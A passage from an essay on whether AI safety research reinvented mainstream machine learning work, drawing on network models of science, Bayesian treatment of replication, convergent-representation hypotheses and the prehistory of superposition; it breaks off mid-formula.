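Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. The ring's advantage depended on the two drugs being almost equally good. In groups of ten with 1,000 patients per round, it fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and they could no longer detect it at 52.5 per cent. The ring's advantage also shrank in larger groups, while the extra time it needed grew. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, fully connected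 groups found the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while rings always found it but took 1,977.

Separation therefore helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the options were hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues found it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They suggested other ways to stop a community from settling on a theory too early, such as encouraging some people to keep working on the less popular theory or requiring more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Researchers can do both while reading everything their colleagues publish.

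Zollman's main historical example has also been disputed. Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but for about thirty years doctors concentrated on stomach acid. The usual explanation is that in 1954 a prominent American specialist, Eddy Palmer, examined 1,180 people, found no bacteria in their stomachs, and persuaded everyone else to stop looking. His method couldn't detect the bacteria responsible. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

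In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Other researchers had failed to reproduce early experiments that implicated the wrong bacteria, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Better communication could have helped, since Palmer had cited an earlier paper that warned about his staining method, and more people might have questioned his result if they had noticed that paper. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which too much communication misled scientists.

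### Experiments on groups that search for solutions

Zollman's doctors choose between two options, but researchers often have to search through a very large number. Theorists picture the possible solutions as a landscape in which better ones are higher up. If the landscape has only one hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top, but on a rugged landscape with many hills, the same strategy can leave a person on a low peak from which every small step leads down. If everyone copies the person who is highest, the whole group may get stuck on a low peak.

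David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching a landscape of this kind. In the long run, groups whose members could see only their nearest neighbours did better than groups in which everyone could see everyone. Mason and Watts, in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people looked for the most rewarding spot on a map. They found the opposite, as groups that spread information quickly did better.

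*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both results by changing how searchers copied each other. It simulated 100 searchers connected in ten ways. When each searcher looked at three others and copied the most successful, poorly connected groups did better in the end, because good but imperfect solutions spread more slowly. When searchers copied whichever solution was most common among the three, well-connected groups did better. Searchers who follow the majority are slower to take up a new solution, so they keep exploring even in a well-connected group. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have behaved more like these majority-followers, since they were especially likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared.

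The kind of problem matters too. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked people to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to combine three ingredients. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which led to better remedies and further ingredients along one of two paths. To get past the third new ingredient on either path, a group needed the third ingredient from both.

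In half the groups, all six members saw one another's remedies after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and members saw only their partner's remedies. From the 36th attempt on, people occasionally visited another pair.

| | All six connected | Three pairs with occasional visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
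| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. Their members quickly copied whoever was most successful, so everyone took the same path, and on average the groups produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. Someone who wanted to try the other path had to give up a good remedy for a worse one, and few did. The divided groups were slower, but their pairs often took different paths and could combine what they had found when they met.

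Seven of the twelve divided groups reached both third ingredients, and all seven went on to combine them. In three of the other five, all the pairs had happened to choose the same path, so they had nothing new to share. Without the visits, even pairs on different paths would have been stuck. Derex and Boyd think the best level of contact outside the laboratory is probably somewhere between isolation and full connection, because small isolated groups also innovate more slowly and lose skills. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) gives the same answer in its subtitle, that "intermediate levels" of separation work best.

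Derex and Boyd attribute the difference from Mason and Watts's result to the design of the tasks. A person searching a map can jump to a distant spot at any time and may find a higher peak there. In the remedy task, people could reach the later ingredients only through the earlier ones. Much research resembles the remedy task, since a method often becomes useful only after years of development.

The experiment closest to machine learning used real data analysis. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) recruited 180 people with training in statistics or data science and ran eight contests, each between two groups working on the same problem. In one contest, participants had to predict a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a model (16,384 possible combinations). Over 15 rounds, each person could add or remove a variable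 or copy someone else's whole model. People in one group saw the top four solutions from their entire group, while people in the other saw the solutions of four neighbours.

After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected group had won all eight contests, and its best solution was 20 per cent better on average. Only the less connected groups found the best possible solution, which they did in four contests. Both kinds of group put equal effort into exploring, but the less connected people spread the same number of attempts over more of the possible models.

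Eight wins out of eight is impressive, but Brackbill and Centola built the contest to match Lazer and Friedman's theory. Whenever a change made a participant's model worse, the software restored the previous version, so nobody could pursue an idea that would make the model worse for several steps before improving it. Participants could copy a solution but couldn't discuss it. Machine learning researchers similarly compete for the best score on shared tests, but they also explain why their methods work and point out each other's mistakes.

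That difference could reverse the result. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated searchers with different skills, each of whom could see possible improvements that others missed. Poorly connected groups did better when searchers mostly copied, while well-connected groups did better when searchers mostly asked their contacts what they would try next. On hard problems, a fully connected group that only copied found worse solutions than the same people working alone. More collaboration improved the best solution anyone found, but the rest of the group needed some copying to benefit from it. Akçakır and colleagues therefore recommend collaborating first and copying later.

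These studies suggest that separation is useful mainly because it stops people from copying a decent solution too soon. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists limited contact as one of several ways to maintain a variety of solutions, along with people's reluctance to change their minds and errors in communication. A community that can maintain this variety in another way has less reason to accept isolation.

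### Credit for being first

*Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture, summarizes two philosophers' arguments that rewards can spread scientists across different lines of work. Philip Kitcher held that scientists who want fame may do better science as a group than scientists who care only about the truth. Michael Strevens held that the priority rule, which gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, encourages a useful variety of methods.

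For example, suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of being the one that works, method B has a 30 per cent chance, and there is a 10 per cent chance that neither will work. If each scientist chooses the more promising method, all ten will choose A, and the group will have a 60 per cent chance of success.

Now suppose that only the first to succeed gets credit, and that everyone using the right method is equally likely to be first. If all ten use A, each has a 6 per cent chance of the credit. Someone who moved to B alone would have a 30 per cent chance, so some people will move. They stop when seven are using A, with a chance of about 8.6 per cent each, and three are using B, with 10 per cent each, because a fourth person using B would have only a 7.5 per cent chance. The group now has a 90 per cent chance of solving the problem, although nobody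 was trying to help the group. If everyone who used the right method got full credit, however late they finished, they would all go back to A.

The priority rule works this way only if scientists know roughly how many others are using each method. That requires contact between groups, whereas Zollman's ring works by limiting it. Scientists may also misjudge how crowded a method is, as structural biologists did when they greatly overestimated their risk of losing a race. The second team in those races also got a good deal of the credit, so scientists have less reason to spread out than the example suggests. The rule also makes scientists secretive early in their work, as Merton noted, so it is harder for others to see which methods are crowded.

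### Which conditions held for AI safety and machine learning?

None of these experiments studied AI safety researchers, so we can only ask how closely those researchers' situation matched the ones where duplication or separation helped.

Some of the problems the two communities worked on were difficult and unsolved. In 2021, for example, nobody could explain in detail how a large language model produced its answers, and any one team was unlikely to work it out. Merton's argument supports having several groups work on a problem like that. It gives much less support to repeating the early work on probes, because NLP researchers had published both the method and its main weaknesses by 2019.

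The two communities also started with different approaches, which kept c fairly low. NLP researchers mostly probed for information in a network's activations, while Olah and his colleagues traced how its components worked together. NLP researchers welcomed the work on induction heads, which suggests that the newer approach had found something theirs had missed. We can't tell whether they would have found it themselves a little later.

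The safety community had less variety, as Casper complained, and the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fits his description. When many teams refine the same basic idea, adding another team does little to protect against the idea being wrong.

The priority rule probably did little to coordinate work between the two fields. A safety researcher who didn't know that NLP researchers had been studying probes for years had no reason to think the topic was crowded, and NLP researchers who didn't read the forums couldn't see what safety researchers were working on. Grants and student interest also pulled people towards one popular area, mechanistic interpretability.

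The two groups eventually made contact, as the pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment did, and some methods now draw on both traditions. But the contact came late for questions that one side had already settled, and nobody planned the separation or chose when to end it.

Safety researchers also didn't need isolation to take a different approach. They brought theirs from computer vision, and they would still have had it if they had read the NLP papers in 2021. The best argument that isolation helped them is that those papers might have discouraged them. Some NLP researchers doubted that anyone could understand a large network one neuron at a time. A student with no strong opinion might have read this and given up on circuits, just as Zollman's doctors give up on a drug after one bad batch of results. That seems less likely for Olah and his colleagues, who had already spent years on the approach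 and had encouraging results from image networks.

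## When does reaching the same idea separately count as evidence for it?

Merton wrote that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, "confirm the truth of the discovery", but he added that scientists have sometimes reached errors independently too. He didn't explain how to tell the two cases apart. Separate studies can share a weakness. The early randomised trials of aprotinin, for example, were each too small to detect a difference in deaths, so their failure to find one was weak evidence that the drug was safe, however many trials there were.

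### What the agreement is about

Agreement between two groups supports different conclusions depending on whether they agree about a finding, a concept or a problem. If both find that a network's middle layers encode tense, that is evidence that the layers do encode it.

When researchers separately invent the same concept, that mainly shows that the concept is useful. Researchers separately derived the branching process for problems as different as the survival of surnames and nuclear chain reactions. This is good evidence that the model is useful for studying things that multiply at random, but it doesn't show that real surnames die out as the model predicts. If brothers tend to have similar numbers of sons, for instance, families break the model's assumptions, but the mathematics is just as useful elsewhere.

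People can also converge on a problem. NLP researchers and safety researchers both wanted to know what language models represent, which suggests that the problem matters, or at least that it looks important to people with different training. Their shared interest isn't evidence for any particular answer. People also choose problems for reasons unrelated to their importance, such as new grants.

### What a second report adds

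When the agreement is about a finding, Bayes' rule shows how far it should change our minds. Suppose that someone is 30 per cent confident in a claim. A team that tests the claim has a 60 per cent chance of reporting it if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The rule is simplest when it uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

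A confidence of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7. The report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 9 to 7, or 56 per cent. A second report from an independent team multiplies the odds by three again, to 27 to 7, or 79 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the second report merely echoes the first. The second team may have copied the first team's code, for example, or thrown out any result that contradicted a famous paper. An echo matches the first report whether or not the claim is true, so the chance of getting the second report after the first is

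- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the claim is false

The second report is now only 1.33 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises the odds of the claim from 9:7 to 12:7, and confidence in it from 56 to 63 per cent.

| Chance that the second report is an echo | Confidence after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 10% | 75% |
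| 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 56% |

Even a doubtful second report is therefore some evidence, unless it is certainly an echo. A team's place on the four-step scale of independence roughly indicates which row applies. A team with no practical access to the earlier work can't have echoed it, but one that knew the work and didn't cite it easily could have.

### When every team has the same flaw

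Shared sources need a separate calculation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared dataset has a flaw that makes every team report the claim, true or not. Otherwise the teams work independently, with the same chances as before. The chance that all n teams report the claim is then

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6ⁿ if the claim is true
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ if the claim is false

| Teams that all report the claim | Confidence if they are independent | Confidence if there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
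|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 49% |
| 2 | 79% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 31% |

The last column rises and then falls almost all the way back to 30 per cent because ten successes out of ten are suspicious. Even if the claim is true, a working test supports it only 60 per cent of the time. The most likely explanation is therefore the flaw, which would have produced the same ten reports if the claim were false. The fall would be smaller if a working test nearly always detected a true effect, because unanimous results would then be normal.

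A new dataset would help more than another team using the same data. If one team confirmed the claim on data that couldn't have the same flaw, its report would count in full and triple the odds that the claim is true.

### Missing failures and chance matches

These calculations assume that we hear about every test. A failure to get the result is also evidence. It happens 40 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false, so each failure halves the odds that the claim is true. If two teams succeed and three fail, the odds are 27 to 56, and confidence is about 33 per cent. If the three failures are not reported, a reader who knows only about the successes will be 79 per cent confident.

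People remember the ideas that match and forget the ones that don't. Comparing 100 ideas from AI safety with 100 from machine learning produces 10,000 pairs. If one pair in a thousand looks alike by coincidence, the comparison will turn up about ten matches, and each may seem striking by itself. Critics who collect matches as examples of waste and defenders who collect them as confirmation are both prone to this mistake, because neither has much reason to list the thousands of pairs with nothing in common.

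Vague ideas match more easily than precise ones. If two groups separately say that networks "learn meaningful concepts", their agreement is weak evidence for the idea. It would be much stronger evidence if both had predicted which layer of a particular network detects curves.

### Different methods

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it holds up when people investigate it in different ways. A standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's use of several techniques to determine Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a fixed amount of a substance. If the techniques had been unsound, they would have agreed only if their errors were about the same size.

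A second method helps most when it would not repeat the first method's mistake. Suppose a probe seems to detect tense, but the past-tense sentences in the dataset happen to be longer. A probe with a new design could also be picking up on length. Testing on sentences of equal length would rule that out, while activation patching would test whether the network uses the information at all. Once researchers have ruled out length, another set of equally long sentences adds little because it checks for the same mistake.

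### Do findings from separate teams hold up better?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this on a large scale. They took published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene, such as the claim that the chemical benzo(a)pyrene reduces the activity of SLC22A3. They compared these claims with data from a project in which robots had exposed many kinds of cell to thousands of chemicals and recorded how the genes responded. Because these measurements hadn't passed through journals, neither editors nor a research community's expectations had filtered them.

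The comparison covered 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles. Danchev and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the robots' data showed a change in the same direction. By that measure, 55.6 per cent of the claims replicated, when chance alone would produce a match about half the time. Only 41 per cent of the effects held across different cells, doses and lengths of exposure, and the rest of the analysis concentrated on those.

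Claims with low support, nearly all from a single paper, replicated 19 per cent more often than chance would predict. Claims with moderate support, from about two papers on average, replicated 16 per cent more often, so a second paper brought no visible improvement. The figure rose to 35 per cent for claims with about three papers and 46 per cent for those with about seven, though the last estimate could be anywhere from 22 to 74 per cent.

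To measure independence, Danchev and colleagues looked at 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper. For each pair of papers, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. For example, if one paper has four authors, another has five, and three people worked on both, the overlap is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. They calculated the overlap in methods and in cited papers the same way.

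Claims from separate teams were much more likely to replicate. Moving from the least to the most independent set of authors multiplied the odds of replication by 6.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 86 per cent. The same comparison for methods and cited papers gave 6.3 and 5.5, but these effects overlap because people who work together tend to use the same methods and read the same papers. When Danchev and colleagues put everything into one model, the number of findings supporting a claim and whether a few people had written most of the papers about it explained most of the difference. A widely supported claim from a community dominated by a few authors was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

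Connected teams also agreed more often. When two papers on the same claim shared an author, they reported an effect in the same direction 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent when they shared none. Danchev and colleagues suspect that scientists often don't publish results that contradict earlier papers.

The study can't prove that independence made the claims more reliable. Outside laboratories may prefer to follow up results that already look solid, and solid results are more likely to replicate no matter who studies them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' data, but this only partly addresses the problem, and the robots' data also contain errors. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if many of the supporting papers partly repeated one another's conclusions.

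### One idea in three forms

Several groups have proposed that different learning systems end up with similar internal concepts. Neural networks may come to resemble one another, and researchers may separately conclude that they do. Both kinds of agreement can come from a shared source, since networks often learn from similar data and researchers often read the same papers.

An early version came from mainstream machine learning. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and compared their neurons, singly and in groups. They used "convergent learning" to mean that separate networks learn similar features, or that groups of features in different networks capture much the same information.

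**Universality.** *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. It reported curve-detecting neurons in four image networks with different designs. The same four networks also had "high-low frequency detectors", which respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These seem to help a network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

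Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They also said the earlier comparisons of neurons weren't conclusive, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies will often be active on the same pictures. Researchers who compare only their activity could mistake them for the same feature. A proper test would establish what each neuron detects, then check that the weights leading to it have the same structure in every network.

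They knew about the earlier work, so this part of the story is not a case of independent discovery. They cited Li and Yosinski's paper, gave "convergent learning" as another name for universality, and thanked Yosinski and his co-author Jeff Clune among the many people who had supported or commented on their work.

**Natural abstraction.** Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, came to the subject from a worry about AI safety. People care about things like trees and other people, not about the positions of atoms, so it would be much easier to tell an AI system what we want if it already had roughly the same concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divides his proposal into three claims:

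1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to distant parts of the world.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many kinds of mind or machine learn approximately the same summaries.

A gas is a good example of the first claim. Its molecules collide so chaotically that information about their exact positions is soon lost. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container stay the same, so someone outside the container needs to know only those. Similarly, a gear in a machine contains a huge number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the machine.

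Wentworth hadn't tested the hypothesis, and wrote that the tools to do so didn't exist yet. He planned to simulate physical systems, calculate which information survives at a distance, and check whether networks trained on the simulations learned it. *Natural Abstractions*, a March 2023 review, formally proved several of his theoretical results but criticised the project's progress and its relevance to alignment. The proofs strengthen the mathematics, but they can't show that people and neural networks learn the summaries it describes.

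*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large networks recover something about the world that produces them.

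Huh and colleagues made by far the most extensive measurements of the three groups. To compare two networks, they did the following:

1. Give both networks the same set of items.
2. For each item, list the k other items that the first network represents most similarly, and do the same for the second network.
3. Calculate what share of the k items appears on both lists, and average this over all the items.

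For example, if k is 10 and the two lists for a picture of a beach share four pictures, the score for that picture is 0.4. With 1,000 items to choose from, chance alone would give an average of about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then compared image networks with language models, giving the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models were more similar to the image networks, although the highest scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. If the score compares each item's 10 nearest neighbours in the two networks, that would be fewer than two neighbours in common. They left open whether this should count as strong alignment.

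They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Certain networks learn by predicting which things occur close together. For these networks, the similarity between the representations of a and b approaches

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur together. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time, they should coincide 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 5 per cent of the time, K is log 5, or about 1.6. In an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures coincide exactly as often as the descriptions do. A network that sees only pictures and one that reads only descriptions would then learn the same values of K.

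Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to depict, so the argument applies only loosely to real networks. But it still implies that fuller captions should bring the two kinds of network closer together, and Huh and colleagues found that they did.

| Hypothesis | What is supposed to converge | Evidence offered at the time |
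|---|---|---|
| Universality | Features and the circuits that compute them | Two kinds of detector in several image networks |
| Natural abstraction | Human concepts and the concepts of other minds or machines | None yet, apart from theory and examples from physics |
| Platonic representation | Which things a network treats as similar | Comparisons of 78 image networks, and of image networks with language models |

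### How independent were they?

Huh and colleagues cited neither *Zoom In* nor the 2015 paper on convergent learning by Li and colleagues. But they and *Zoom In* both cited two of the main papers on measuring similarity between networks, by Maithra Raghu and colleagues (2017) and Simon Kornblith and colleagues (2019), as well as a 2014 paper by Daniel Yamins and colleagues that compared artificial networks with the brain. The two groups were therefore drawing on the same literature. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) later made the missing connection, describing Huh and colleagues' hypothesis as a formal version of the observations that began with Li and colleagues in 2015.

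Huh and colleagues didn't present the idea as new, either. They surveyed a decade of experiments, including some in which researchers joined the first half of one image network to the second half of another and found that the combination still worked. They also pointed to philosophers who had argued that science converges on the truth.

Wentworth took the most independent route, building on his own earlier posts about information, chaos and physical systems rather than on comparisons between networks. But he also had the least evidence. A conjecture is much weaker evidence than a reported result, because people may propose an attractive idea whether or not it is true, and philosophers have found this one attractive for a very long time. If someone is only 1.1 times as likely to propose the idea when it is true as when it is false, their proposing it would raise a confidence of 30 per cent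 to just 32 per cent.

### What later tests found

By 2026 researchers were arguing about how to measure convergence. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is the number of layers. If researchers compare every layer of one 12-layer network with every layer of another and keep the best match, they choose from 144 scores. With 48 layers in each network, they choose from 2,304, so the best score will tend to be higher by chance.

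To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, and calculated how similar the networks appeared by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger networks largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. The trend remained clear for measures that compare each item's nearest neighbours, including the kind that Huh and colleagues had used. Two networks might therefore both place a wolf close to a husky but place a bus at different distances from them.

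Even this more modest conclusion is disputed. In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The untrained networks can't have learned anything about the world, so the paper attributes much of their similarity to their shared design. NLP researchers had reached a similar conclusion about probes by 2019. However, trends in this similarity measure largely vanished under Gröger and colleagues' correction, so the exact size of the gap may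 not mean much. The result also doesn't rule out convergence on particular features, which training might produce even as it makes networks less alike overall.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what they are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, warning that some of the apparent alignment could come from spurious correlations. It recommends studying how networks use their representations to perform tasks.

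In their November survey, Barez and colleagues treat universality and the Platonic hypothesis as versions of the same idea, and distinguish a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that networks develop similar algorithms or patterns of computation, perhaps with different internal representations. Researchers have found recurring features, attention patterns and circuits that support this. The strong form is that the representations themselves converge, and Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for this fragile.

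### Does convergence reveal the world or the learner?

Even if networks do converge, this could be a fact about the networks and their training rather than about the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, compares them to sharks and dolphins, which separately evolved similar bodies because both needed to swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different.

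The post gives an example from image recognition. A standard network and a person will both recognise a picture of an apple, but a change that a person barely notices can make the network confidently classify it as a toaster. The network's concept of an apple therefore matches the person's on ordinary pictures but not on altered ones. Networks that process each picture at several resolutions are harder to fool, and the alterations that do fool them make sense to people. For instance, making such a network classify a cloud as a mountain requires adding a dark outline and turning the white parts into snow. The more human-like concepts depended on a design choice.

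One reader replied that the most important pressures are nearly universal, since every learner needs to predict well with limited time and memory. If so, it may not matter much in practice whether learners converge because of how the world is or because they are similar to each other. That seems plausible for basic concepts such as solid objects, but less so for concepts that networks learn from human writing. Networks trained on the same websites could agree about what "good" means simply because they learned from the same people's writing.

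Researchers could separate these explanations by varying what the networks share, such as their data, design and training objective. Olah and colleagues suggested an even stronger test, using artificial networks to predict a feature nobody has yet seen in a brain and then looking for it there. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. A shared dataset or design would not easily explain a successful prediction.

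### How much the agreement adds

The three hypotheses are too different for evidence about one to transfer easily to the others. For example, high-low frequency detectors support universality because several networks have them. But Olah and colleagues hadn't expected to find them and were initially confused by them, so the detectors aren't evidence that networks learn the concepts people use. Similarly, two networks could represent the same pictures as most alike while using different circuits, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis better than universality.

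Several groups reaching a similar idea therefore adds little evidence that it is true. One group built openly on the 2015 paper, another used much of the same literature, and Wentworth had no results to report. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the measurements, which would be just as convincing if one group had thought of the hypothesis and everyone else had tested it.

The agreement is better evidence that the question matters. Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether what they learned about one network would apply to others. Wentworth wanted to know whether AI systems would share human concepts, and Huh and colleagues thought convergence might let people use pictures to train better language models. These are different reasons to care about the same question, and a flaw in one wouldn't affect the others.

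## Did safety motives lead to different experiments?

If worry about dangerous AI led safety researchers to run experiments that nobody in machine learning had run, then part of what critics call reinvention was new work on an old subject. Three good test cases are superposition, learning from human preferences, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. All three have well-documented predecessors, so the earlier and later experiments can be compared.

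### Patinkin's test

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a test for whether two people have made the same discovery. Economists often cite Michał Kalecki as an independent discoverer of the theory that John Maynard Keynes published in 1936 in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. In *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory*, Patinkin (1989) argued that a scientist deserves credit for a discovery only if it is part of the "central message" of their writings, which shows that they "really meant it". He had rejected the claims made for Kalecki and for the Stockholm school, a group of Swedish economists, in his earlier book, *Anticipations of the General Theory?*. They mostly worked on different problems from Keynes.

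By Patinkin's test, two works are the same discovery only if they have the same central claim. Merton's scale of resemblance measures how much of an idea the earlier author had, whereas Patinkin's test also depends on how much emphasis the author gave it. Suppose the hypothetical 2017 paper on tense had mentioned in a footnote that a network's activations sometimes contradict its output. Patinkin would give the paper no credit for the idea, even if the footnote stated it well.

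*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that Patinkin's test is too narrow to account for some German economists who anticipated Keynesian theories and applied them before Keynes's book came out. Their central message differed from his, and they later rejected parts of his economics. Similarly, in AI, an old paper with a different central message may still contain a method that would save a later team months of work. Patinkin's test can be used to judge whether two groups made the same discovery, but not whether the second group should have read the first group's work.

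### Superposition before 2022

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. The experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made it a standard topic in interpretability, but several older lines of research had covered parts of the idea.

Neuroscientists had long asked how a group of neurons can represent more things than it has members. In a 1989 paper, Simon Thorpe used the example of 16 objects that combine four shapes with four colours. A brain needs 16 neurons if it uses one for each object, and eight if it uses one for each shape and each colour. Four are enough if each object has its own pattern of active and inactive neurons, since four neurons have 16 such patterns, but they can then represent only one object at a time.

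In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the brain's visual system uses sparse coding, which describes each input as a combination of a few elements from a large set. Mathematicians later developed compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

In machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote in an influential review that they wanted networks to "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. In a disentangled network that draws faces, one dimension might control the lighting and another the angle of the head. Many researchers then tried to train such networks, and "entanglement" became the usual word for the mixing of these factors.

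Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, came closest to the later idea. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

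v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

According to their theory, more common senses get larger weights. If a word has two senses and one accounts for three-quarters of its uses, the weights should be about 0.75 and 0.25.

To test this, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of words into artificial ones, trained vectors for them and compared those vectors with the theory's predictions. For one common type of embedding, the average similarity was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They then used sparse coding to find about 2,000 directions that could be combined, a few at a time, to approximate every word's vector. A direction for clothing might link one sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket". They described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition", so the term and much of the idea were published six years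 before the toy models.

### How the toy-model experiment worked

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features, so it is hard to prove that the network stores more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves. Their basic experiment had five steps:

1. Create artificial inputs, each a list x of n numbers, with one number per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Give each feature an importance Iᵢ.
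2. Compress each list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, by calculating h = Wx. Column i of the grid of weights W is the direction that the network uses for feature i.
3. Reconstruct the list with the same weights, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Here b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero.
4. Train W and b to minimise the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by importance.
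5. Repeat this for different values of S and inspect the directions. A direction with a length near 1 means that the network has stored the feature, and a length near 0 means that it has dropped it. If two directions aren't at right angles, their features interfere with each other.

In one version, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

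Rare features can share space with little error because they seldom occur together. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network gives the features weights of 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstructs them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It reconstructs (0.8, 0) perfectly, since h is 0.8, and (0, 0.6) perfectly, since h is −0.6. But if x is (0.8, 0.6), then h is 0.2 and the network returns (0.2, 0), which is badly wrong.

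The table compares this arrangement with a network that stores only the first feature and always makes the same best guess for the second. It assumes that both features are equally important.

| How often each feature is present | Average squared error when storing one feature | Average squared error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

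Elhage and colleagues also trained networks without the ReLU in step 3, and these never used superposition. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had already analysed networks of this kind, and a version of their result explains why. The loss, which training tries to reduce, behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

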